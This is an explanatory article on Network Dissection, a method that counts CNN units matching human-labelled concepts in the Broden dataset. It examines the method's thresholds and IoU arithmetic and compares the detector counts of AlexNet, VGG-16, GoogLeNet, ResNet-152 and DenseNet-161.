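# Network Dissection: comparing the interpretability of neural networks by counting units that match labelled concepts

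## What is being compared: units, concepts and network architectures

Network Dissection measures how closely individual units in an image-recognition network correspond to visual concepts that people have words for, such as lamps, grass or the colour red. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced the method at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *Network Dissection*. A researcher runs a trained network on images in which the concepts are already labelled, checks where in the images each unit responds most strongly, and counts how many different concepts the units in a given layer match. This count is used as a measure of interpretability, which Bau and colleagues defined narrowly as alignment with a set of human-labelled concepts. It lets researchers say that one network is more interpretable than another, though they still disagree about how much such a comparison reveals about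 the two networks.

### Layers, units and activation maps

The method applies to convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which take in an image as a grid of pixels and pass it through a series of layers. Each layer computes new grids of numbers from the previous ones. A convolutional layer does this with filters, which are small blocks of weights, often 3 by 3 positions wide. The network applies each filter at every position of the input, multiplying the values there by the weights and adding up the products. Rectification then replaces negative sums with zero. The resulting grid is an activation map, and the output channel that produces it is a unit. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them so that the network's final output, a score for each possible label, is right as often as possible.

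AlexNet, a 2012 network and the oldest in the comparison, has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5. For each image, the 96 units in conv1 each produce a 55 by 55 map of values, and the 256 units in conv5 each produce a 13 by 13 map. A high value in a map means that the unit responds strongly to that part of the image. Three fully connected layers follow conv5, and each of their units takes input from the whole previous layer and produces a single value with no position. Network Dissection in its original form scores convolutional layers because the score depends on where in the image a unit responds.

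Each value in an activation map depends on only part of the image, called its receptive field. With one layer of 3-by-3 filters, the field is 3 by 3 pixels. A second such layer makes it 5 by 5, and a third 7 by 7. Pooling layers, which shrink the maps by keeping, for example, only the largest value in each small square, make the field grow faster. In AlexNet, it grows from 19 pixels a side after the first layer and its pooling to 195 after the fifth. A unit in the first layer can therefore respond to an edge or a colour, but hardly to a whole armchair.

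Those figures are upper limits. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) found the region that matters in practice by covering small patches of an image one at a time, at about 5,000 positions, and recording how much a unit's activation changed. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, the region after the fifth layer measured about 72 pixels a side, a little over a third of the theoretical width.

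### The five architectures

Two training techniques come up repeatedly in the comparisons. Batch normalization works on the small batches of images that a network processes at each training step. For each unit it subtracts the mean μ of the unit's values over the batch and divides by their standard deviation σ, after which two learned numbers, γ and β, set a new scale and offset:

y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

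Batch normalization keeps the values in a deep network within a workable range and speeds up training. It normalizes each unit separately, so it does not itself mix units. Dropout sets a random share of activations to zero at each training step, which discourages the network from relying on any single activation. After training, no activations are dropped.

VGG-16 is a plain stack of layers like AlexNet, but deeper. As described in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), it has 13 convolutional layers, all with 3-by-3 filters, and 3 fully connected layers. Simonyan and Zisserman tried an older kind of normalization on a smaller version, saw no gain, and left it out of VGG-16.

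In *Going deeper with convolutions*, Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) departed from the single stack of layers by building GoogLeNet from modules. Each module applies filters of three sizes to the same input in parallel and joins their maps into one output. The network has 22 layers with weights and about a twelfth of AlexNet's parameters.

Adding layers alone eventually stops improving accuracy. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that a plain 34-layer network had a higher error rate on ImageNet than an 18-layer one, 28.5% against 27.9%. They introduced shortcut connections, which add a block's input x to its output, so that the block computes F(x) + x and has to learn only the change F. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, and they used the same design to build the 152-layer ResNet-152. They put batch normalization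 after every convolution and used no dropout.

DenseNet-161 connects more of its layers directly. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, described a design in which each layer receives the maps of all earlier layers in its block, stacked instead of added together, so individual layers can be narrow. In PyTorch's settings for the 161-layer version (*Source code for torchvision.models.densenet*), each layer contributes 48 new maps, and 2,208 have accumulated by the end of the last block.

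| Network | Layers with weights | Units at the last convolutional stage | Size of each map | Batch normalization in the published design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8 | 256 | 13 × 13 | no |
| VGG-16 | 16 | 512 | 14 × 14 | no |
| GoogLeNet | 22 | 1,024 | 7 × 7 | no |
| ResNet-152 | 152 | 2,048 | 7 × 7 | yes |
| DenseNet-161 | 161 | 2,208 | 7 × 7 | yes |

For GoogLeNet and DenseNet-161 the unit figures count all the maps that the last module or block passes on.

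The width column matters a good deal because Network Dissection gives each unit at most one label. AlexNet's conv5 therefore cannot match more than 256 concepts, however clear its units are, while ResNet-152 has more units at its last stage than the 1,197 concepts on the method's list. The two networks also differ in nearly everything else, including depth, normalization and dropout, so a difference in their counts does not by itself identify the cause.

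### What the networks learn to do

Most of the networks compared were trained on one of two image collections. ImageNet contains 1.2 million pictures of objects in 1,000 classes, many of them animals. Places contains pictures of scenes, in categories such as kitchen, living room and coast, and comes in two versions, Places205 (2.4 million images, 205 categories) and Places365 (1.6 million images, 365 categories). Networks trained on either collection learn to assign a single label to the whole image. For example, the training data in Places labels a picture as a bedroom but does not mark the bed.

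Self-supervised training uses tasks made from the data instead of human labels. A network might have to colour a grey image, reorder the shuffled pieces of a picture, arrange video frames in sequence, or predict the sound that goes with a scene. Researchers had usually compared such networks by how well their activations worked for classification on standard benchmarks. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) proposed the concept count as a second measure in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer journal account of the method, and applied it to 12 self-supervised networks. All but one used AlexNet or an architecture derived from it, so that comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the training task. The journal version also added DenseNet-161.

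### From naming units by hand to scoring them

The idea of attaching concepts to units came from the 2014 study of scene networks. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues took two copies of AlexNet, one trained on ImageNet and one on the 205 categories of Places, and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to name what the units responded to. For each unit, a worker saw the 60 images that activated it most strongly, cropped to the region of the response. The worker described the common theme in free words, marked the images that did not fit it, and placed the theme in one of six groups ranging from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. As a check, workers could submit the task only if they rejected three decoy images with strongly negative scores. A unit's precision was the share of its images that fitted the theme. The breakdown by type of concept used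 only units with precision above 75%, about 60% of each layer.

In both networks, the early layers had mostly units for colours and simple patterns, while the later layers had more units for objects and scenes. Surprisingly, the scene network had more object units than the ImageNet network, which was trained on objects. According to the workers' labels, the scene network's last convolutional layer had 15 units for buildings, 9 for people and 6 for lamps, and each lamp unit seemed to respond to a different type of lamp. The ImageNet network had 15 units for dogs.

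The likely explanation is that objects help to tell scenes apart. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues removed labelled objects from bedroom pictures one at a time, always choosing the object whose removal lowered the correct category's score least, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed was still there in 87% of cases. They also found that the number of units for each object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appears in scene images, and 0.84 with how often it was the most useful object for identifying a scene category. Both correlations come from a single network, but they fit the idea that training on scenes produces units for whatever distinguishes the scenes.

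The evidence has limits that carried over into later work. Of the 256 units in that layer, 115 did not detect objects. The workers also judged only the images that activated each unit most strongly, so a unit labelled "lamp" might respond moderately to many things that are not lamps. The method was also impractical for comparing networks. At 60 images per unit, people would have to look at almost 123,000 images for the last layer of ResNet-152 alone, and Zhou, Bau and colleagues cited the growing size of networks as the reason human evaluation was unsuitable. Free descriptions are also hard to count, since one worker may write "lamp" where another writes "light"; the 2014 study had to map its workers' words onto a standard list of objects by hand.

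A more basic doubt was whether single units are the right things to name. Some units, now called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. In an early example from *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), an image generated to activate one unit in a fully connected layer blended a yellow dog with a bathtub. A concept can also be spread over many units. A layer with n units turns each position in an image into n numbers, which define a point in n-dimensional space. Each unit is one axis of that space, and each weighted combination of units is another direction in it. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) reviews work in which such a direction matched a single feature although the individual units did not.

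Superposition is a proposed explanation for this. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, and a network in superposition stores more than n features by letting their directions overlap. For example, a layer of two units can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart in the plane. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, reading along its direction gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which rectification turns into zero. If two features are present, both at strength 1, each reads as 0.5. The arrangement works tolerably as long as the features seldom occur together. Neither unit corresponds to a single feature, so inspecting one unit at a time would reveal little about the three features the layer represents.

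In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations" of them. They compared the images that most strongly activated a single unit with those that scored highest along a random direction in the same layer. In networks trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet, the images in the random sets seemed to share a theme just as often. If that is right, the names from the 2014 study don't show that single units are special, because any random mixture of units would have earned a name too. The two findings do not strictly contradict each other. The workers in 2014 named single units and had no random mixtures to compare them with, while the 2013 comparison was made by eye and produced no number.

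Bau and colleagues replaced human workers with a fixed collection of images labelled for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. They scored each unit by how well its strongest activations coincide with each labelled region. They argued that the scores are "comparable across networks" because every network is tested on the same images and concepts. The same scoring can be applied to random mixtures of units, which made the 2013 claim about them testable. Earlier work led them to expect that many concepts would be spread across several units, but they scored single units because they wanted to know how far a network separates concepts into individual variables. This property is different from accuracy and from how much information a layer contains. The project page for *Network Dissection* describes the interpretable units observed so far as "just a hint" that networks may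 not be completely opaque.

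## How the count is computed

Network Dissection scores units against a collection of labelled images called Broden (from "broadly and densely labelled"). Bau and colleagues made it by merging five existing collections, so that the labels would range from colours to whole scenes.

### The labelled images

Broden has 63,305 images, according to the slides of a talk by Bau and colleagues, and 1,197 concepts in six categories.

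| Category | Average number of images per concept | Concepts | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 491 | 584 | Pascal-Context and ADE |
| Scene | 38 | 468 | ADE |
| Part | 854 | 234 | Pascal-Part and ADE |
| Texture | 140 | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Material | 1,703 | 32 | OpenSurfaces |
| Colour | 59,250 | 11 | computer-generated |

Labels for objects, parts and materials mark individual pixels, while texture and scene labels apply to the whole image. A program labelled every pixel with one of eleven common colour names.

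The five collections used different labels, which Bau and colleagues merged so that each concept corresponds to an English word. They joined synonyms, except for 29 that were too general (such as "machine" for "car"), ignored positions such as "left" and "top", and kept only labels with at least ten images. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg" has the labels cat, leg and black in Broden.

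The categories in the table add up to 1,376, more than the stated 1,197 concepts, probably because some words belong to two categories. "Skyscraper", for example, is both an object and a scene. Most of the listed concepts are objects and scenes. A unit that responds to something outside the list gets a low score, however consistently it responds.

### From activations to a score

The researcher first runs the trained network on all of Broden and records each unit's activation maps. This takes no further training. In AlexNet's conv5, a unit produces 13 × 13 = 169 values per image, or about 10.7 million values in total. The next step is to find a threshold T for the unit such that only 0.5% of these values, about 53,500 of them, lie above it:

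P(a > T) = 0.005

Here a is the unit's activation at any position in any image. Each unit has its own threshold, so a unit with generally large activations has no advantage over one with small activations. The thresholds also give every unit roughly the same total area of "strong" response, whether it responds to something rare, something common or nothing in particular.

The labels have the resolution of the image, 227 by 227 pixels for AlexNet, so the method enlarges the 13 by 13 map to the same size. It uses bilinear interpolation, in which values change evenly between neighbouring positions, and places each original value at the centre of its receptive field. Zhou and colleagues pointed out that a unit's actual response may be off-centre, which can shift the enlarged map by a few pixels. CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a faster version of the code, uses a different upsampling function,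 which changes the results slightly.

All pixels where the enlarged map is at or above T form the unit's mask for that image. The method ignores the rest of the map, and it also ignores how far above T a value lies. It then compares the masks with the labelled regions of each concept:

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

M(x) is the unit's mask in image x, L(x) is the region labelled with the concept, and the bars stand for the number of pixels. The numerator is the number of pixels in both regions, and the denominator is the number in at least one of them. The fraction is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.

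Both sums run over all the images before the division, so the result is a single score for the whole dataset, not an average of per-image scores. Suppose that in one image the mask covers 600 pixels and a car covers 1,000, with 400 in common. This image alone would score 400/1,200, or 0.33. If a second image has a car of 3,000 pixels and the unit does not respond strongly anywhere in it, the two images together score 400/4,200, or about 0.10. Every instance of the concept that a unit misses therefore lowers its score, as does responding elsewhere.

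The sums leave out images that have no label in the concept's category. Otherwise, a unit that detects stripes would score lower for responding to a striped shirt in a street scene, because only the texture photographs have texture labels. The drawback is that the score for "striped" doesn't reflect how the unit responds to street scenes. This may help explain why, as Bau and colleagues reported, the method labelled a conv4 unit in a scene-trained AlexNet "chequered" when human annotators had called it a window detector.

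The method repeats the comparison for every pair of unit and concept, about 306,000 pairs for conv5, and labels each unit with the concept that has the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, the unit is a detector for the concept. A unit's IoU may exceed 0.04 for several concepts, but under the published rule only the concept with the highest IoU counts.

### Detectors, unique detectors and the detector ratio

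A layer can look quite different depending on which of three measures is used to summarize it. The number of detectors is the number of units with an IoU above 0.04. The number of unique detectors, the method's headline score, is the number of different concepts that those units match. The detector ratio is the number of unique detectors divided by the number of units in the layer.

In their talk, Bau and colleagues gave the example of AlexNet trained on Places365, where 81 of the 256 units in conv5 are object detectors, for 40 different objects. Units 144 and 200 both match "mountain", with IoUs of 0.13 and 0.11, so they count as two detectors but one object. Counting objects only, the detector ratio is 40/256, or 16%.

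The choice between these measures can change which network scores higher. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba reported 774 object detectors for 84 different objects in a ResNet-152 trained on Places, twice as many objects as in AlexNet. But the ResNet-152 layer has 2,048 units, so the ratio of unique detectors to units is only 4%. They preferred the number of unique detectors because it better reflects the diversity and coverage of the concepts in a layer, but acknowledged that it might favour large networks.

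*102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, from MIT CSAIL, where the method originated, is a fuller example. It lists every conv5 unit in AlexNet trained on Places205. The 102 detectors are divided by category: 53 units detect 32 objects, 35 detect 20 textures, 8 detect 7 scenes, 3 detect 3 parts, 2 detect one material and 1 detects a colour. The total of 64 concepts counts "skyscraper" twice, once as an object and once as a scene.

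The number of unique detectors can change a lot while the total number of detectors stays fairly steady. MIT CSAIL's *88/256 units covering 29 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* describes a network early in training, when ten units matched grass and nine matched sky. MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* describes the same network late in training, when it had only 11 more detectors but more than twice as many unique ones. The headline score thus depends partly on how little the units duplicate each other, since ten good grass detectors in a layer add no more to it than one.

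The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released departs slightly from the published rule. Its counting script treats the six categories separately, so a unit that exceeds 0.04 for both an object and a texture counts in both categories. The histogram script for object detectors works the same way. The 81 object detectors in the talk therefore probably include some units that match a texture or a scene even better, whereas MIT CSAIL's list gives each unit one label.

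Two further differences matter to anyone reusing the code. The script calculates its ratio by dividing the number of all detectors, not just unique ones, by the number of units. For objects in the AlexNet example, this would give 32% instead of 16%. The script's overall total for unique detectors also sums the ordinary detectors in each category, apparently by mistake. The plotting script ignores that total and uses the unique count for each category.

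### What an IoU of 0.04 requires

An IoU of 0.04 is a low bar in absolute terms. Let m be the share of pixels in the unit's mask, c the share that the concept covers, and i the share in both. Then

IoU = i / (m + c − i)

and the unit passes if i is greater than 0.04(m + c)/1.04. If the mask and the concept each cover 0.5% of the pixels, i has to be above 0.0385%, which is about 8% of either area. A unit can therefore count as a lamp detector although 92% of its mask lies on things other than lamps. Whether such a unit deserves the name is a separate question, but the match is at least well above chance. If the mask fell on the images at random, only 0.5% of it would lie on lamps, and the IoU would be 0.0025.

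Most detectors are closer to this threshold than to a perfect match. The example units on Bau and colleagues' project page have IoUs from 0.058 to 0.293. Even the best of these, a ResNet unit for trains, would have only about 45% of its mask on trains if the mask and the trains covered equal areas.

How demanding the cut-off is depends on the size of the concept. For a mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels, the formula gives the following requirements:

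| Share of pixels covered by the concept | Share of the mask that must lie on the concept | Share of the concept that the mask must cover | Highest possible IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 4% | 100% | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 4.6% | 23% | 0.20 |
| 0.5% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 1.00 |
| 2% | 19% | 4.8% | 0.25 |
| 5% | 42% | 4.2% | 0.10 |
| 12.5% | 100% | 4% | 0.04 |

The last column follows from the highest possible IoU, which is the smaller of the two areas divided by the larger, because the overlap can't be larger than the smaller area. With a mask of 0.5%, this maximum falls to 0.04 when the concept covers 0.5%/0.04 = 12.5% of the pixels or 0.5% × 0.04 = 0.02%. No unit can count as a detector for a concept that covers 12.5% or more, or 0.02% or less, even if it responds only to that concept.

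For large concepts, the mask is too small. A unit that responded only to sky, and to every patch of sky, would still fail if sky covered 15% of the pixels, because its mask would contain a thirtieth of the sky. For rare concepts, the mask is too large. In a set of 20,000 images, 0.02% of the pixels equals four full images. An object that appears in ten images and fills a tenth of each adds up to one full image, so a unit's IoU for it would be at most 0.01. Broden's minimum of ten images per label therefore admits objects that no unit is likely to match. Zhou and colleagues mentioned a related case: a unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools would have a low IoU with "chair" and might not count as a detector.

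These limits assume that the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels in the images used for the score, which is only roughly true. The method sets T on the small activation maps, and enlarging them changes the share of pixels above T somewhat. More importantly, the method sets T using all of Broden, while the IoU uses only the images labelled for the concept's category. The 47 textures have 140 images each on average, so at most 6,580 images, about a tenth of the collection, have texture labels. If all of a unit's strongest activations fell in those images, its mask would cover about 5% of their pixels instead of 0.5%. The limits for textures would then be ten times higher, and no texture would be too common to match. A unit that responds mainly to street scenes would have a much smaller mask in the texture images, so its limits would be lower.

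The arithmetic may partly explain why units match so many textures. Textures make up about 4% of Broden's concepts but 20 of the 64 that AlexNet matched in MIT CSAIL's list. Since a texture label fills the whole image, the average texture covers about 2% of the texture photographs, which is well within the range that a unit can match. Many of the 584 objects are probably too rare to match. The number of concepts in a category is therefore a poor guide to how many a network could match.

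### How much depends on the two thresholds

Bau, Zhou and their co-authors chose both thresholds, 0.5% for the activations and 0.04 for the IoU. Zhou and colleagues tested the activation threshold on AlexNet trained on Places205, varying the share of activations above T from 0.25% to 4%. The method found fewer objects when the share was below 0.5%, and labelled more units with colours, textures and large regions when it was above. For example, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses at 0.5%, but the best label for both was "brown" at larger shares.

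The formula shows why colours gain so much from a loose threshold. Every pixel has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers about 9% of the pixels. If a unit's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels, about 74% of the mask would have to lie on such a colour for the unit to pass. If the mask covers 4%, only 13% of it would have to, and a mask placed at random would already have about 9% of its area on the colour. This is consistent with AlexNet having only one colour detector, a unit for red, at the standard setting.

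Zhou and colleagues chose 0.5% to find the specific concepts to which units respond. That is a reasonable aim, but the standard setting reports only "horse" for a unit that "brown" also describes correctly. "Horse" describes the unit's strongest responses, and "brown" describes a wider range of them. The published test also covers only a single layer of one network, so it doesn't show whether a different setting would change the ranking of networks.

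Later work changed this threshold. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) took its labels from a segmentation network instead of Broden, and its script *dissect_all.sh* doubles the share of activations in the mask to 1% while keeping the IoU cut-off at 0.04. The larger mask moves the limits on a concept's size to 0.04% and 25% of the pixels. Because both these limits and the labels differ, counts from the two versions are not directly comparable.

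As for the IoU cut-off, Bau and colleagues wrote that other values change the number of detectors in every network but that "relative orderings remain stable". They showed no data for this, and neither did the journal version. MIT CSAIL's list for AlexNet does make it possible to see how strongly the numbers react in one network. Recounting it with other cut-offs, using the scores as listed to two decimals, gives these totals:

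| Lowest IoU counted | Detectors | Unique detectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 175 | 97 |
| 0.04 (MIT CSAIL's own count) | 102 | 64 |
| 0.06 | 65 | 45 |
| 0.08 | 30 | 25 |
| 0.10 | 16 | 14 |

Doubling the cut-off from 0.04 to 0.08 removes more than half of the concepts. Many units also score very close to the cut-off. Of the 28 units with a listed score of 0.04, 12 count as detectors and 16 do not, because their unrounded scores are just below 0.04. A small change in the procedure, such as a different way of enlarging the maps, could move some of these units across the cut-off. A difference of a few concepts between two networks is therefore weak evidence that one is more interpretable than the other.

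A count such as "64 concepts" is meaningful only with its cut-off, but the ranking of networks could still be stable across cut-offs, depending on how the scores are distributed in each network. If one network had many units just above 0.04 and another had fewer units with much higher scores, a stricter cut-off would reverse their order. The released code includes a file with the unit labels and scores for all the networks in the 2017 comparison, so other researchers can repeat the count at different cut-offs and check whether the ranking changes.

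## Comparisons of networks already trained: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet

Researchers designed these networks to classify images accurately, not to have units that match concepts. Bau and colleagues compared four of them at the last convolutional layer, where most detectors appear. ResNet-152 had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues added DenseNet-161, which came second. They concluded that deeper architectures seem more interpretable, but noted that layer structure also differs between architectures.

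### Counts for individual networks

The published charts show the totals as bars without numbers. Zhou and colleagues give exact numbers for objects in AlexNet and ResNet-152, with one version of each network trained on ImageNet and another on Places. The last two columns follow from their numbers and the layer widths.

| Network and training data | Units that detect objects | Different objects | Share of all units that detect objects | Different objects divided by all units |
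|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 49 | 21 | 19% | 8% |
| AlexNet, Places | 81 | 40 | 32% | 16% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 858 | 75 | 42% | 4% |
| ResNet-152, Places | 774 | 84 | 38% | 4% |

ResNet-152 matches about twice as many objects as AlexNet after training on Places, and more than three times as many after training on ImageNet. More of its units also match the same object, nine to eleven on average compared with about two in AlexNet.

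In *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs*, a separate group (Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues, 2021) counted detectors for all six categories of concept. They needed a baseline for a new training method, so they downloaded standard versions of AlexNet and VGG-16 and scored them on Broden with the original thresholds. AlexNet's last convolutional layer had 54 unique detectors after training on Places365 and 49 after training on ImageNet. VGG-16 had 119 and 89. VGG therefore leads AlexNet for both training sets, by far more than a few units near the IoU cut-off could explain.

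The absolute numbers seem less reproducible. MIT CSAIL's list has 64 concepts for AlexNet trained on Places205, and Bau and colleagues ranked Places365 above Places205, so their count for AlexNet on Places365 was probably at least 64. Varshneya and colleagues found 54 for AlexNet on Places365. A discrepancy of ten concepts is twice the gap between the two versions of AlexNet in the later study. It could come from a different copy of the network or a detail of the code.

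VGG's rank above GoogLeNet may also hold only for networks trained on scenes. The 2017 chart by Bau and colleagues appears to order networks from the highest total to the lowest. All three VGG networks whose training included the Places scene dataset come before every GoogLeNet, but the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, an object dataset, comes before the VGG trained on ImageNet.

### Places against ImageNet

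Training on Places generally gives a higher count than training on ImageNet. Bau and colleagues ranked the training sets as Places365, then Places205, then ImageNet. They gave the same explanation as the 2014 study, that objects help to tell scenes apart. The order of the two Places collections is less consistent, since VGG has a higher count in the chart when trained on Places205 than on Places365. Combining ImageNet with Places365 did not produce the highest count in either AlexNet or VGG.

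Networks trained on Places have a clearer advantage in the variety of objects they detect than in the number of detectors. The ImageNet version of ResNet-152 has 84 more object detectors than the Places version but matches nine fewer kinds of object. Dogs are the most common match in the ImageNet networks, which is unsurprising for a training set with so many animal classes. Zhou and colleagues found that the most common match in the Places networks was water for AlexNet and airplanes for ResNet-152.

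Fine-tuning, in which a trained network continues training on a different dataset, is a stronger test of the effect of training data. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places365, the number of unique object detectors fell at first and then kept rising. When they fine-tuned a Places365-trained AlexNet on ImageNet, the number slowly declined. The architecture stayed the same, so the opposite trends must be due to the training data.

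In conv5, 139 of the 256 units kept their concept when training moved from ImageNet to Places, and 135 did in the other direction. Of the 117 units that changed in the first case, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape and 31 to one with a similar texture. For example, one unit that had matched white dogs ended up matching waterfalls. A unit's label can therefore change completely while the unit still responds to some of the same visual features.

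Many of Broden's labels come from pictures of scenes, so the dataset may suit networks trained on scenes, and fine-tuning does not remove this possible bias.

### Layer by layer

In AlexNet, Bau and colleagues found mostly colour and texture detectors in conv1 and conv2, and more object and part detectors in conv5. This agrees with what human workers described in 2014. In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues compared several layers of AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, all trained on Places365. Object and scene detectors became more common in the later layers of every network.

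Varshneya and colleagues reported the following numbers of unique detectors:

| AlexNet layer | Places365 | ImageNet | VGG-16 layer | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 6 | 5 | conv3-3 | 9 | 10 |
| conv2 | 12 | 20 | conv4-3 | 50 | 48 |
| conv3 | 22 | 34 | conv5-1 | 62 | 59 |
| conv4 | 36 | 28 | conv5-2 | 75 | 53 |
| conv5 | 54 | 49 | conv5-3 | 119 | 89 |

The number of unique detectors rises at every step with Places training, but with ImageNet training it dips just before the last layer in both networks. AlexNet also has more unique detectors in conv2 and conv3 when trained on ImageNet than when trained on Places. The advantage of Places therefore applies to the last layers, and comparing the two versions of AlexNet at conv3 would have led to the opposite conclusion.

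Zhou and colleagues took the layer-by-layer results as evidence that greater depth encourages more complex concepts. This is well supported within one network, but it is a weaker explanation of why one network scores higher than another, because the last layer of a shallow network is also its deepest. Later layers are often wider too. For example, the ResNet-50 layers compared in *From Colors to Classes* (2025) grow from 64 units to 2,048. The vision transformers in that study, which process an image as a sequence of patches, have 768 units in each of their 12 layers, so they are better suited to studying depth separately from width.

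### Self-supervised networks and a captioning network

Bau and colleagues found that the self-supervised networks, nearly all versions of AlexNet, had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. None came close to the counts for AlexNet trained on ImageNet or Places. If the bars of this chart are also in order of height, the network trained to track objects through video scored highest among the self-supervised ones, and the one trained to put video frames in order scored lowest, just above an AlexNet with random weights.

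The individual matches suggest that units represent what the task requires. The network trained to add colour to grey images had almost no colour detectors, because it never received colour as input. Its best match was the texture "dotted", with an IoU of 0.140, while its best object match, sky, was only 0.048. The network trained to predict sounds had a detector for cars (0.063) and one for heads (0.061), and cars and people both make sounds. A network trained to reassemble shuffled pictures matched heads with an IoU of 0.091. These explanations are plausible, but Bau and colleagues offered them after seeing the results. The networks had roughly the same architecture but learned from different images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the task.

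Zhou and colleagues also trained a network to write captions, using COCO, a collection of photographs with five human-written captions each. A ResNet-18 processed the photograph, and a second network, an LSTM, wrote the caption from the ResNet-18's output. Both started from random weights. Many object detectors appeared in the last convolutional layer of the ResNet-18.

Captions name objects but do not mark where they are, so the result shows that object detectors can form without category labels. It is weaker evidence about how captions compare with other kinds of training, because the self-supervised networks were mostly AlexNets and the published comparison includes no ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet or Places.

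### The raw count and the detector ratio

VGG-16 replaces ResNet-152 in first place when the networks are ranked by detector ratio. Varshneya and colleagues counted 119 detectors in VGG-16, a ratio of 23%. ResNet-152 would need 471 unique detectors in its 2,048 units to match that, but the axis of the 2017 chart ends at 350.

Even VGG's lead on the ratio depends on the training data. Varshneya and colleagues calculated the ratio over the last two convolutional layers together. Among networks trained on Places365, VGG-16 scored 0.189 and AlexNet 0.176. Among those trained on ImageNet, AlexNet, which is at the bottom of the main ranking, scored 0.150 and VGG-16 0.139. The pattern is the same for the last layer alone, where VGG-16 scored 23% and AlexNet 21% with Places365, and VGG-16 scored 17% and AlexNet 19% with ImageNet.

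The raw count may favour large networks, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledged, but it is a sensible measure of how many different concepts a layer's units match. Adding a hundred unlabelled units would lower the ratio without removing any of those concepts.

The ratio has the opposite bias. Broden contains only 1,197 concepts, so ResNet-152 could not exceed 58% even if it matched every one of them, while AlexNet could reach 100%. The ratio also penalizes duplicates, which are more common in wide layers. A researcher who wants to know how likely a given unit is to have a label needs the share of units that are detectors, which neither measure gives. For objects, that share is 42% in ResNet-152 and 19% in AlexNet with ImageNet, and 38% and 32% with Places.

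### How far width explains the ranking

| Network | Place in the ranking by unique detectors | Units in the last layer | Layers with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1 | 2,048 | 152 |
| DenseNet-161 | 2 | 2,208 | 161 |
| VGG-16 | 3 | 512 | 16 |
| GoogLeNet | 4 | 1,024 | 22 |
| AlexNet | 5 | 256 | 8 |

The wider network has more unique detectors in eight of the ten possible pairs. The exceptions are ResNet-152, which has more than the slightly wider DenseNet-161, and VGG-16, which has more than GoogLeNet despite having half as many units. With only five networks, this agreement between width and detector count is not strong evidence, since a random ordering would match the order by width at least this well about one time in nine.

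Depth predicts the ranking exactly as well as width does, because both put the five networks in the same order. Accuracy does little to distinguish between them. In their talk, Bau and colleagues listed ImageNet error rates of 15.3% for AlexNet, 8.5% for VGG, 7.8% for GoogLeNet and 4.4% for ResNet, which is also the same order. The ranking therefore supports the claim that deeper networks are more interpretable no better than it supports the claim that networks with wider last layers match more concepts.

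VGG-16's last layer is twice as wide as AlexNet's and has 2.2 times as many unique detectors when the networks are trained on Places365 and 1.8 times as many when they are trained on ImageNet, so the increase is almost proportional to width. From AlexNet to ResNet-152, the width grows eightfold, but the number of different objects detected grows only 2.1 times with Places and 3.6 times with ImageNet. The gains probably shrink because additional units increasingly match concepts that the layer already detects. Widening AlexNet alone also raises its count, which supports a direct effect of width.

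The number of unique detectors also depends on a layer's position in the network, even among layers of the same width. In VGG-16 trained on Places365, it rises from 50 at conv4-3 to 119 at conv5-3, although both layers have 512 units. VGG-16's conv3-3 has only 9 unique detectors, while AlexNet's conv5, which also has 256 units, has 54.

A fairer comparison would draw equally large random samples of units from each network. A sample of 256 of the 2,048 units in the ResNet-152 trained on Places would contain about 97 object detectors on average. If every object had the same number of detectors, the sample would cover about 59 objects, well above AlexNet's 40. But if nearly all the duplicates belonged to a single object, it would cover only about 11. The totals alone therefore can't show which network's sample would cover more objects. Researchers could find out from the unit labels that Bau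 and colleagues released.

### Transfer accuracy

Bau and colleagues also asked whether networks with more object detectors are more useful for new tasks. They left each network unchanged and trained a linear support vector machine on the activations of its last convolutional layer. This simple classifier multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The first test used action40, a set of photographs of 40 human activities, and Zhou and colleagues added two collections of scenes (indoor67 and sun397) and one of objects (caltech256).

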